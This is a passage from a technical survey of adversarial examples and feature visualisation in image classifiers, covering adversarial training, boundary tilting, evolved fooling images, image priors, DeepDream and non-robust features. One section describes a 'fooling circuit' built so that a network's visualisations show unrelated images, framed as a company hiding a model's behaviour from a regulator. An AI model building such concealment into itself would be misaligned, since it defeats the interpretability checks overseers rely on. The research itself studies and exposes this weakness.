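Training on fast gradient sign examples reduced the network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network was still overconfident in its mistakes, with an average confidence of 81.4%. The researchers tested it with the same one-step attack they had used in training, so the result is only weak evidence of resistance to stronger attacks.

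Random noise was not an effective substitute for adversarial examples in training. Networks trained on digits with noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial perturbations still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of adversarial digits, depending on the type of noise. The linear explanation predicts this failure because the expected dot product between random noise and any fixed direction is zero. Most noisy images therefore do not train the network to resist changes in the direction that causes errors.

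The effect of adversarial training is easiest to see in logistic regression. With labels y of 1 or −1, the worst perturbation lowers the margin y(w·x + b) by ε times the sum of |w|, written ε‖w‖₁. The loss on adversarial examples is therefore

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

Every weight adds to the first term, so a weight is worth keeping only if it improves the margin by more than an attacker can gain from it. Once the classifier has a comfortable margin, the adversarial term fades, but ordinary weight decay stays at full strength. Goodfellow notes in his 2016 slides that linear models gain less from adversarial training than neural networks, because linear models cannot learn a step function. A neural network's output can change abruptly between two classes and stay nearly constant around the training images.

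Goodfellow and colleagues also displayed the first-layer weights of the maxout network as images. After adversarial training, these filters were much more localised and easier to interpret. The logistic regression formula suggests that this is because small weights scattered over irrelevant pixels contribute little to accuracy but give an attacker more to exploit, though the researchers did not test this explanation. They judged interpretability by their own inspection, but the result was an early sign that resistance to attack and readable visualisations are connected, and later pictures of robust models support this.

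### Linear classifiers that resist the attack

The derivation gives the size of the shift but not the size of the lead that the attacker must overcome. For two classes, the smallest successful ε is

lead / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

In the example with 150,528 values, the weights sum to about 1,505. If the correct class leads by 10, an ε of 0.0066 is enough to close the gap, but if it leads by 500, ε has to be 0.33. Tanay and Griffin object that Goodfellow and colleagues considered only how the shift grows with the number of pixels. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the score grows just as fast, so the ratio of the shift to the score stays the same.

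They tested this on 3s and 7s from MNIST by enlarging the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and training a linear SVM at each size. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. To make them misclassify 99% of the digits, they needed perturbations with L2 norms of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both amount to a typical change of 0.16 per pixel, although the large images had more than 50 times as many pixels.

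They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class ignored the left half and gave every pixel on the right about the same weight. If that weight is 1, a black image scores 0, a white one scores 5,000, and the border is at 2,500. A change of 0.007 per pixel shifts the score by only 35. To reach the border, an attacker must turn the whole right half mid-grey, which people would also see as halfway between the classes.

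This example is artificial, but it refutes the claim that linear behaviour in many dimensions always produces adversarial examples. Their existence depends on whether the classifier's weights follow the difference that people see.

Tanay and Griffin add that the perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are plainly visible and resemble an average 3 minus an average 7, while GoogLeNet's look like fine-grained noise. Goodfellow and colleagues had said that the MNIST pattern was not readily recognisable as related to 3s and 7s. Part of the disagreement may arise because Tanay and Griffin follow the gradient itself, while the sign method changes every pixel by the same amount, including those whose weights are close to zero.

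### Boundary tilting

A small example shows how the tilted border in Tanay and Griffin's own explanation works. Suppose images have two pixels, with values measured relative to the average. Images in one class are near (1, 0) and those in the other are near (−1, 0). The second pixel is always 0, so it carries no information about the class.

The weights (1, 0) give a border exactly halfway between the classes, at a distance of 1 from each. The weights (0.1, 1) label every image just as well, because the second pixel is always zero in real data. But this border is tilted and lies only 0.1 from the images, so an attacker can push an image across it by changing almost nothing but the second pixel. The same can happen in any direction in which images vary very little. In one calculation, where the variance along such a direction is a millionth of the variance across the border, tilting the border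 from 9° to 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of the images.

The researchers measured tilt as the angle between a classifier's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose average image is closer. In the black-and-white problem, the angle was zero. They then replaced 5% of those images with pure noise, so that no simple rule could fit all of them. An SVM with suitable regularisation stayed within 3° of the nearest-centroid classifier. An SVM without regularisation fitted every noise image but tilted by 87°. Barely perceptible, noise-like perturbations could fool this second SVM, as they can GoogLeNet, although it was linear and had the same number of inputs as before.

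On MNIST, they trained SVMs with seven levels of regularisation. The angle rose from about 4° at the strongest level to 83° at the weakest. Accuracy on test digits was highest between these extremes, so some tilt was useful, but beyond that point the SVM was only fitting quirks of the training digits. Similarly, Karpathy's classifiers with the smoothest weights were the hardest to fool but not the most accurate.

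Tanay and Griffin suggest that overfitting also causes tilting in deep networks, but they did not test this on a deep network. The evidence on transfer counts against overfitting as the cause, and Levine points out that the existence of adversarial examples in simple models does too. But tilting does not have to come from overfitting. Two networks could tilt in the same low-variance direction because that direction helps predict the label in all the data, and their errors would then transfer.

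*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) applies the idea to adversarial training and conjectures that it removes the border's tilt along low-variance directions. The loss gradient is roughly perpendicular to the border, so it would then point along directions in which real images vary, and a picture of it would look more meaningful. This would also fit the more readable filters of 2014.

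### What later work keeps and rejects

Later theory has moved away from the claim that linearity and many dimensions are enough to explain adversarial examples, but the role of dimension is still in dispute. Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested that role in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, using photographs of seeds and food and AI-generated pictures. They shrank large images to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, and trained 192 networks, each at a single size. As the resolution rose, the average squared change per pixel needed to make a network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly tended to fall.

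This appears to contradict the experiment with enlarged digits. The results probably differ because Tanay and Griffin created their extra pixels by interpolation, which adds no detail, while a high-resolution photograph contains fine patterns that a network can learn to use. When the extra pixels add new detail, the lead may grow more slowly than the sum of the weights. Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

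Some theorists have argued from geometry alone, without assuming linearity, that any classifier must have adversarial examples. Their proofs assume that the images of each class are spread fairly evenly through a high-dimensional space. Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume each class occupies, using extra rotated, cropped or filtered copies of the images, and found that it shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. With these estimates, one well-known lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative, so it does not guarantee that any exist. Robust classifiers may therefore be possible for such data, even though standard training does not find them.

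Networks with random weights provide a different test because they have learned nothing and so cannot have overfitted. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) is part of the theoretical work on these networks. It cites an earlier paper in which, according to its title, a single gradient step finds adversarial examples in random two-layer networks. The part of the 2014 account that has lasted best is this idea that the gradient near an image guides an attacker well enough that almost no searching is needed.

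Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look instead at the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They sampled this set by gradient ascent from random noise. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the set had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while the set of photographs of a class had only about ten by the same measure. They argue that a set with so many dimensions passes close to every image, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were harder to fool.

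That correlation does not show that high dimension is enough to cause adversarial examples either. In Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem, any pixel can change a little without affecting the label, so the images labelled "white" also fill a region with the full number of dimensions, yet no black image is near that region. A complete explanation must also account for why trained networks' decision boundaries are so close to photographs. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, still found no consensus on the mechanism and proposed that the cause is how networks pack many features into few units.

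## Optimising from noise, with and without image priors

Adversarial examples start from photographs. Researchers who started from noise usually wanted a readable picture of what a network had learned, but at first they rarely got one. In their 2014 paper on fooling images, Nguyen and colleagues write that they had hoped for recognisable images of each class. Instead they got static and abstract patterns, which the networks labelled with near certainty. Over the next three years, researchers got readable pictures by restricting the images the search could produce, though these restrictions may also remove patterns that the network relies on.

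### Evolving images against a fixed network

Nguyen and colleagues mostly used an evolutionary search, which needs a network's outputs but not its gradients. They ran it on LeNet, a small network with an error rate of 0.94% on MNIST digits, and on a copy of AlexNet that mislabelled 42.6% of ImageNet photographs.

The search stores one image per class, the one with the highest probability of that class so far. In each round, it picks a stored image at random, changes a copy of it and runs the copy through the network. The copy replaces the stored image for any class in which it gets a higher probability. A descendant of the best "starfish" image can therefore become the best "baseball" image.

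The researchers encoded the images in two ways. In the direct encoding, evolution starts from random noise and mutates the pixel values themselves. Each value initially has a 10% chance of being picked for mutation, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. The other encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network, a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour. Evolution changes the functions and connections in this network, so one mutation can alter the whole image. For example, a Gaussian function of the horizontal position makes the left half of the image mirror the right half, and a sine function of the vertical position repeats a pattern down the image.

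People had already used the pattern encoding on Picbreeder, a website where visitors breed images by choosing the ones they like. AlexNet's top label for these images was often related to the name the breeder had given. The encoding can therefore produce images that both people and networks recognise, so it cannot be the only reason the evolved images looked so strange.

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
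|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (MNIST) | Pattern network | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Pattern network | 5,000 | 88.11% |

AlexNet was much harder to fool with static, although the direct encoding still reached 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. AlexNet was about as confident on the pattern images as on real photographs. According to *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015), its median confidence was 86.7% on the validation photographs it labelled correctly and 60.3% on all validation photographs.

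The researchers produced a third kind of fooling image by gradient ascent, which they ran until the probability of one class reached 99.99%. When they also applied a weak image prior, shrinking every pixel value by 1% at each step, the images became more recognisable and the average confidence was still 98.6%.

### Features without an object

Many of the pattern images make some sense to a person who knows the label. In Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the "starfish" combines orange with a watery blue, the "baseball" shows red stitches against white, and the "remote control" is covered with a grid of buttons. The search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, so the image need not show a whole object.

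Many images repeated the same element. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand, the confidence fell slightly in many cases, so the extra copies had been raising it. They concluded that the networks tend to learn local features rather than the overall structure of objects. A network that had learned the structure of a remote control should lose confidence when an image contains far too many buttons.

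AlexNet's confidence was lowest for dogs and cats. ImageNet has many classes of each, and the researchers offered two explanations but did not test which was right. The network may have overfitted less on dogs and cats because it had seen so many of them. Or the softmax may be responsible, because an image that raises the score for "Japanese spaniel" probably raises the score for "Blenheim spaniel" too, and neither probability can then get close to 100%.

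"Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" tested whether the images exploited quirks of one network by giving pattern images evolved for one network to another. Two copies of AlexNet with different random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, when chance agreement would be about 0.1%. Two copies of LeNet agreed on 46.0%, with chance at about 10%. Both copies were at least 99% confident in the same label for only 6.1% of the images with AlexNet and 27.3% with LeNet. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, agreed on 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet and 17.3% of those evolved for AlexNet.

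The images therefore contain features that several networks use, along with detail tuned to one network. Averaging the outputs of three networks with different designs did not prevent fooling either. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 classes.

### Teaching a network to reject fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make a network harder to fool by training it to label fooling images as a separate class, but this hardly helped. They added an eleventh class of 6,000 pattern images to MNIST, trained a new LeNet and evolved images against it. They repeated this 15 times, adding 1,000 new fooling images each round, until the extra class made up about a quarter of the training set. The network's median confidence in the newly evolved images dropped to 72.5% in the fourth round and 76.1% in the seventh, but was at least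 97% in every other round and ended at 99.15%.

The same method seemed to work on ImageNet. The researchers added 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class has, and the median confidence for newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%.

They then gave the retrained AlexNet 70 recognisable images from Picbreeder, and it put 45 of them in the "fooling" class. It had evidently learned to recognise the pattern encoding rather than to tell when an image contains no object. This would explain why retraining failed on MNIST, since pattern images are easier to distinguish from photographs than from digits. The ImageNet result is therefore little evidence of resistance to fooling images made in another way.

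Nguyen and colleagues suggested a different remedy, a model that also estimates how probable an image is. It could discount a confident label on an image unlike its training images. They could not test this because the generative models of the time did not work well on images as large as ImageNet's. Image priors apply a similar idea to the search instead of the network, making improbable images harder to reach.

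### Total variation

*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) lists several recurring faults in the fooling images from gradient searches: extreme pixel values, fine regular patterns and copies of a motif with no overall arrangement.

Fine patterns may come partly from the design of the networks. *Feature Visualization* points to layers that move their filters across the image several pixels at a time. Suppose a filter three pixels wide, with all its weights equal to 1, moves along a row two pixels at a time. It covers every second pixel twice and the others once, so the gradient of the summed response alternates between 2 and 1. Gradient ascent then produces stripes on a blank image even though the filter has none.

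Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, penalised this kind of detail directly. They wanted to reconstruct a photograph from the response Φ₀ that it produced in a chosen layer, starting from noise:

minimise ||Φ(x) − Φ₀||² + λR(x)

Here Φ(x) is the layer's response to the image x, and R is the image prior. One of their priors sums the sixth powers of the pixel values, which keeps the values within a normal range. The other is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

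R(x) = Σ ((difference to the right)² + (difference below)²)^(β/2)

A single row of five pixels shows what the exponent β does.

| Pixel values | Penalty, β = 1 | Penalty, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 (sharp edge) | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 (gradual slope) | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 (stripes) | 4 | 4 |

Both versions suppress fine stripes. With β = 1, the penalty for a sharp edge is no larger than for a gradual slope, so edges stay sharp. But this version left isolated spikes in the reconstructions, because in two dimensions the penalty for a large change is often smallest when the change is confined to a tiny spot. With β = 2, the spikes disappeared, but edges looked washed out. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* reports the same trade-off at β = 1.5.

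Reconstructions made with these priors showed that several layers of AlexNet retain enough information to produce nearly photographic images. This seems to conflict with adversarial examples, where nearly identical photographs produce very different outputs. Other researchers had found the reverse effect in SIFT, a hand-designed method for describing images. By adding a little noise, they could give any two photographs almost the same SIFT description. Mahendran and Vedaldi resolved the conflict by pointing out that such attacks add structured, fine-grained noise that is very unlikely to occur in natural images. Their prior keeps reconstructions away from that noise.

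### Shrinking, blurring and clipping

Yosinski and colleagues replaced the penalty with an operation on the image. The computer takes a step up the gradient, applies the operation r to the result, and repeats:

x ← r(x + η∇a(x))

This is easier to program and allows operations that do not correspond to any penalty. One operation multiplies every pixel value by slightly less than 1, which suppresses extreme values much as Simonyan and colleagues' L2 penalty did. Another suppresses fine patterns by blurring the image. If each pixel's new value is half its old value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, the stripes 0, 1, 0, 1 turn into an even grey after one step, while the edge 0, 0, 1, 1 only softens to 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1. Because the computer applies the operation repeatedly, only patterns that the gradient keeps restoring remain.

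A third operation sets the faintest pixels to zero, to remove weak background patterns that each raise the activation only a little. Nguyen and colleagues tried a version that cleared the faintest 20% of pixels after every step, and the images became slightly sparser. Yosinski and colleagues found that several operations together worked better than any one alone, and chose the settings from a random search.

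One detector in the fifth convolutional layer of their network responded most strongly to dog faces, which appeared in all nine of its top training images. It also responded to flowers on a blanket in front of a webcam. Their optimised images partly showed this second response, but the top nine training images contained no flowers.

Blurring still discards real edges along with noise, so *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) went back to total variation. After each gradient ascent step, the method searches for a nearby image with low total variation, which smooths flat areas but keeps sharper boundaries.

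### DeepDream

In June 2015, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka described related experiments at Google in *Inceptionism*. To make a "banana" from noise, they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. The search did not work well without this requirement. Their pictures of dumbbells included muscular arms, and they suggested that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Photographs of dumbbells on their own would be a natural way to test this, but the post does not describe such a test.

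The images that made the post famous came from a different search, which starts from a photograph and amplifies whatever a chosen layer already detects. *Feature Visualization* gives the quantity to maximise as the sum of the squared activations in the layer. Its gradient is

Σ 2aᵢ∇aᵢ

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i. A unit with an activation of 3 therefore has three times the influence of a unit with an activation of 1, even if both respond equally to changes in the pixels. If part of a cloud slightly excites a bird detector, the first step makes the cloud more like a bird, which excites the detector more and increases its influence on the next step. Low layers add strokes and simple ornaments. High layers add whole objects, often animals, because the network had seen mostly animals in training.

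Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) says that the company released the code as DeepDream and that a small art movement grew around it. The post distinguishes DeepDream, which shows what a network finds "interesting" in an image, from later visualisations of single neurons.

DeepDream and an adversarial search can start from the same photograph, but DeepDream fills it with birds and dogs while an adversarial search leaves it looking unchanged. One reason is that DeepDream doesn't limit the size of its changes. It also strengthens features that the photograph already excites, while an adversarial search looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. Finally, *Feature Visualization* credits the DeepDream group with two new restrictions, optimising at several scales and randomly shifting the image by a few pixels before each step. The random shifts suppress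 patterns that excite a unit only when they line up exactly with its filters.

### Random transformations and a new set of coordinates

*Feature Visualization* extends this to small random rotations and changes of scale. The image has to excite the unit after each of these transformations, so a pattern that depends on precise alignment does little to increase the unit's activation.

A filter with the weights 1, −1, 1, −1 gives a response of 4 to matching one-pixel stripes, but −4 when the stripes shift by one pixel, so the average over the two positions is zero. If the stripes in both the image and the filter are ten pixels wide, a one-pixel shift still leaves 80% of the response. Random shifts therefore remove the finest patterns and hardly affect broad ones, without directly penalising sharp edges.

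The other technique in the article changes the numbers that the computer adjusts. An image can be written as a sum of waves, from coarse ones that span the whole picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. This is its Fourier transform. In natural images the coarse waves are much stronger. The computer stores the strength c of each wave as

c = sz

where s is large for coarse waves and small for fine ones, and z is the number that the search adjusts. If g is the rate at which the activation rises with c, then it rises with z at the rate sg. A step of size η therefore changes z by ηsg and c by ηs²g. With the same g, a wave whose scale s is ten times larger moves 100 times as far.

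The method still allows fine patterns, but they grow slowly, and the image with the highest activation is the same as before. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the method changes where the search ends or only how fast it gets there. With all other restrictions turned off, the pictures still had fewer fine patterns, but the search seemed to keep improving however long it ran, so it never reached a final answer. Most of the pictures in the article took 2,560 steps in these coordinates, with colours treated in a similar way and the image randomly shifted, resized and rotated at each step.

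The article also shows that measuring distance with the L∞ norm has the opposite effect and strengthens fine patterns. The steepest direction under that norm is the sign of the gradient, which the fast gradient sign method uses as its perturbation. Those perturbations therefore look noisy partly because of how the attacker chose to measure distance.

### Patterns that a prior can hide

A prior can mislead. The two-pixel score from the first section, 2x₁ − x₂, is highest for the image (1, 0), a bright pixel next to a dark one. Subtracting 5(x₁ − x₂)², a total variation penalty with β = 2, changes the best image to (1, 0.9). Someone looking at this almost evenly bright image would conclude that the score measures brightness and would miss that brightening the second pixel lowers the score.

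In a real network, nobody knows in advance which patterns play the role of that dark pixel. *Feature Visualization* places the methods on a spectrum. At one end, an unrestricted search produces noise that the article compares to adversarial examples. At the other end, a search through existing photographs always gives realistic results, but they may show things that merely accompany what the unit detects. Stronger priors move the results towards the photographic end. The strongest priors are generators trained on photographs, which give the most lifelike results but can make it unclear whether a detail comes from the network under study or from the generator.

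One argument for removing noise is that it does not occur in photographs, so the network's response to it is irrelevant to how it classifies them. Mahendran and Vedaldi make this argument about adversarial noise, and it is reasonable for strong noise. But photographs may contain faint versions of the same patterns, which a network could use to choose the right label. A prior would then hide a feature that matters. Some robust models give readable images without any prior, so the noise cannot be an unavoidable product of the search.

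A separate essay, also titled *Feature Visualization*, observes that researchers repeatedly adjust the objective and its settings based on how the pictures look to them, without registering the procedure in advance. This selects for methods that produce meaningful-looking pictures, so such pictures are weak evidence that networks see as people do.

### Testing what people learn from the pictures

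A better test is whether the pictures help people predict what a network will do. In the experiment by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues described earlier, people correctly chose between two photographs 82% of the time after seeing synthetic examples and 92% of the time after seeing photographic ones. If they guessed whenever they did not know the answer, they knew it in about 64% and 84% of trials, respectively.

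*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) reports that a 2021 follow-up by Zimmermann and colleagues similarly found little explanatory advantage for synthetic images over natural images that strongly excite the same unit. Geirhos and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that people often struggle to understand the synthetic images. That is a harsh reading of the 82% result, but the studies do count against the claim that synthetic images explain a unit better than a good set of photographs.

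The first experiment gives photographic examples an advantage because participants had to judge new photographs, which resemble photographic examples more than synthetic ones. The experiment therefore does not measure how well either kind of example prepares someone for an unusual input, such as the flowered blanket that activated a dog-face detector.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues use visualisation to check an existing interpretation. Researchers often look for a concept such as "horse" in a layer by training a linear classifier on its activations, and take the classifier's weights as the direction for that concept. The team trained such classifiers for 148 concepts, with an average accuracy of 81%. They then trained a second set whose positive examples were all images that the first classifiers had wrongly accepted, so none contained the concept. These classifiers still averaged 74%. Accuracy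 alone therefore does not show that a direction represents its concept, and the team uses visualisations to look for the unrelated cues that some of these directions pick up.

### Networks built to show the wrong picture

Geirhos and colleagues asked whether someone could deliberately make feature visualisations misleading. Besides the added units described earlier, which stay inactive on photographs, they built a "fooling circuit". Suppose a network has a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. The circuit is meant to produce a unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a donut.

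The circuit includes a small classifier, E, which returns 1 for a photograph and 0 for any image from a visualisation search. This is an easy task, because the search starts from noise and never produces anything much like a photograph. Two further units pass on the donut signal or the feather signal:

B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

With k = 100, the donut unit D at 5 and the feather unit F at 8, a photograph gives B = 0 and C = 8, so A copies the feather unit. During a visualisation, B = 5 and C = 0, so A copies the donut unit and the gradient moves the image towards donuts.

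The classifier was right 99.49% of the time on held-out images. Geirhos and colleagues put such a circuit behind every class in the last layer of Inception-V1, an ImageNet network, and shuffled all the visualisations. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different version of the circuit, they made units' visualisations show the Mona Lisa.

Only someone who controls the network can do this, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that such a scenario may rarely be plausible. Their example is a company that wants to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator. The regulator could look for suspicious circuits or use a different visualisation method, since the attack assumes that the method stays fixed. The demonstration proves that the pictures can be completely unrelated to how the network responds to photographs.

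The experiment on an unmodified Inception-V1 is more relevant to ordinary research. For each class, the researchers compared the activations caused by photographs with those caused by an optimised image of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class would score 1 and photographs of different classes would score 0. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third.

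Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their result supports this for class pictures made with the method of *Feature Visualization*, but differences in background could account for part of the missing similarity. Photographs of one class often share a background, such as sky behind airplanes, which an optimised image may lack. The test also covers only units in the last layer, which they chose because those units are supposed to detect known classes.

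They advise using the pictures to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and looking at photographs as well. Someone determined to deceive could still get around both checks, because other researchers have manipulated the photographs that appear to excite a unit most.

### What a maximum says about the rest of a function

Geirhos and colleagues also approached the problem mathematically. They supposed that a user knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, knows those two values, and wants to predict the activation for some other image. They proved that, for neural networks in general, no method can guarantee a smaller error than guessing the midpoint of the two values, which is wrong by at most half the range. This is because for every network there is another with the same two images and values that behaves differently elsewhere. The user cannot even be sure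 whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The negative result also covers linear scores if the image has more than one pixel. Consider these two scores, with pixels between 0 and 1:

- 2x₁ − x₂
- 0.1x₁ − 2.9x₂ + 1.9

Both scores have their maximum of 2 at (1, 0), so a perfect visualisation would be the same for both. They also share a minimum of −1 at (0, 1). But on the all-white image (1, 1), the first score is 1, which is nearer the maximum than the minimum, and the second is −0.9, almost the minimum.

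This failure depends on the constraints on the search. If the search fixes the L2 size of the image at 1, as Erhan and colleagues did in 2009, and allows negative values, it returns (0.89, −0.45) for the first score and about (0.03, −1.00) for the second. These pictures make the two scores easy to tell apart, and together with their activation values they determine both scores completely. No such constraint is enough for a deep network, since its function can bend anywhere away from its maximum. The theorem's standard is demanding, though, because it covers every function of a given kind. Trained networks may be more regular than the worst case, and experiments with people can measure how much the pictures help in practice.

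Geirhos and colleagues suggest either building networks with more predictable structure or moving away from activation maximisation altogether.

### A distribution in place of one image

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the second course. Instead of the single image with the highest activation, they look for a whole distribution of images. Its average activation must reach a chosen level, and among all distributions that meet this condition it must be the closest to natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The answer has a simple form:

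q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(βs(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of an image x among natural images, s(x) is the activation, and β sets how strongly activation influences the result. The method gives more weight to natural images that excite the feature.

Suppose there are three kinds of photograph, with natural probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% and activations of 0, 1 and 3. There is also a noise pattern with a probability of one in a billion and an activation of 10. Activation maximisation would return the noise. With β = 1, the new distribution gives the photographs about 67%, 18% and 15%, and the noise almost nothing. But with β = 3, the noise gets more than 99%. The formula does not exclude adversarial patterns, and how likely they are depends on β.

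Zhou and colleagues also compare their approach with collecting every image above an activation threshold. Such a collection tends to contain mostly images that barely pass, and a slightly different threshold can change the examples a person sees. In a two-dimensional toy problem, they matched the average activation of the two methods at three levels, and their reweighted distribution was closer to the original each time, by 18% to 26%.

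One approach generates images with a diffusion model, which is trained to turn noise into realistic pictures, and steers it with the activation of features from DINOv3, a recent vision model. It treats an explanation as interpretable when its images are close to natural ones. If a network relies on a pattern that people cannot see, an explanation that meets this definition cannot show it. Because the diffusion model supplies the realism, it is again hard to tell which details come from the network.

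### An image that outdoes a face

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* avoids generators because, with one, a face in the result might reflect the generator's training on faces instead of the selectivity of the cortical area. The paper runs its search for seven areas of the cortex on TRIBE v2, the model of brain activity mentioned earlier, which works from the responses of a video model.

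Their search, which they call free of priors, still uses Fourier coordinates on a 64 by 64 grid, which rules out the finest detail, and mildly penalises the strength of the waves. Neither restriction favours faces in particular, so the face-like images that appeared in every run for the face area are good evidence about the model.

The best of these images had a predicted activation of 0.339 in the face area, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face. The comparison uses only one portrait, and other photographs might score higher. Nobody measured a real brain's response. The roughly fourfold gap is still striking, because the image looks less like a face than the portrait does. The paper attributes the gap to the search finding patterns that excite the model more than anything in natural images.

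The images were not always specific to their targets. The image made for V3, an early visual area, was predicted to activate neighbouring V4 more strongly (0.251) than V3 itself (0.179). For an area that responds to scenes, the search produced parallel lines that the researchers would not call a scene.

They also ran the search for the face area in colour, which gives it three times as many numbers to adjust. The activation barely changed, from 0.339 to 0.343. Eyes, a nose and a mouth are still recognisable, but the picture now has a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture that they describe as adversarial.

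## Perturbations as predictive features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that photographs contain faint patterns that mean nothing to people but help to predict the label. An ordinary classifier learns to use these patterns because training rewards anything that improves accuracy. An adversarial perturbation replaces the faint patterns of one class with those of another, so the network's prediction changes while people see no difference. This account contrasts with Mahendran and Vedaldi's defence of image priors, which was that the noise the priors remove hardly ever occurs in photographs.

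### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues use "feature" for any function f that turns an image into a number, whether or not a network computes it. They rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1, they define three terms:

- A feature is ρ-useful if E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, where E is the average over images and their labels.
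- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful if E[min y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where the minimum is over all permitted perturbations δ.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can then reverse its relationship with the label.

Suppose images have two pixels. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages only 0.1 and −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05. An attacker may move an image by an L2 distance of 0.2.

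| | First pixel | Second pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.57 | −0.89 |
| Accuracy when used alone | 84% | 98% |
| Accuracy when used alone, under attack | 79% | 2% |

The second pixel predicts the label better than the first, although a person would hardly notice how it differs between the classes. The most accurate linear classifier weights each pixel by its class average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. It classifies 98.7% of ordinary images correctly, but only 9% of images under attack.

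In the earlier example of a tilted border, the heavily weighted pixel carried no information about the class. Here the pixel is informative, and a classifier would rely on it even with unlimited training data.

### Images rebuilt from a network's features

Nobody can list all the features in a set of real photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to select them. They started with CIFAR-10:

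1. They trained a network called ResNet-50 adversarially, against perturbations with an L2 size of up to 0.5. They found the perturbations by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several gradient steps and moves the image back whenever it passes the limit.
2. For each training photograph x, they recorded g(x), the activations in the layer just before the class scores.
3. They took another training photograph at random and changed its pixels by gradient descent to bring its activations close to g(x).
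4. They stored the result with the label of x.

The class scores are linear functions of g(x), so g(x) contains every feature the network uses to choose a label. The search started from a random photograph, so anything left over from that photograph was, on average, unrelated to the new label. The search used no image prior beyond keeping pixel values between 0 and 1.

The researchers then used standard training to train a new network on the rebuilt images, and tested it on ordinary photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the features of a network that had not had adversarial training. The control images look mostly like the random photographs they started from, so their labels appear wrong.

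In the table, robust accuracy is the share of test photographs that a network still labels correctly under attack. A perturbation with an L2 size of 0.5 typically changes each pixel value by about two grey levels.

| Training images | Training method | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Original photographs | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
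| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

With the smaller perturbations, changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 4.49% to 48.20%. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method. But the new network was much less robust than the one whose features it had learned from. Under the same attack, it scored 77.33% on the rebuilt images it had trained on, 62.49% on new rebuilt images and 48.27% on ordinary test photographs. The shortfall therefore comes partly from a failure to generalise and partly from differences between rebuilt and real images.

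### Learning from labels that look wrong

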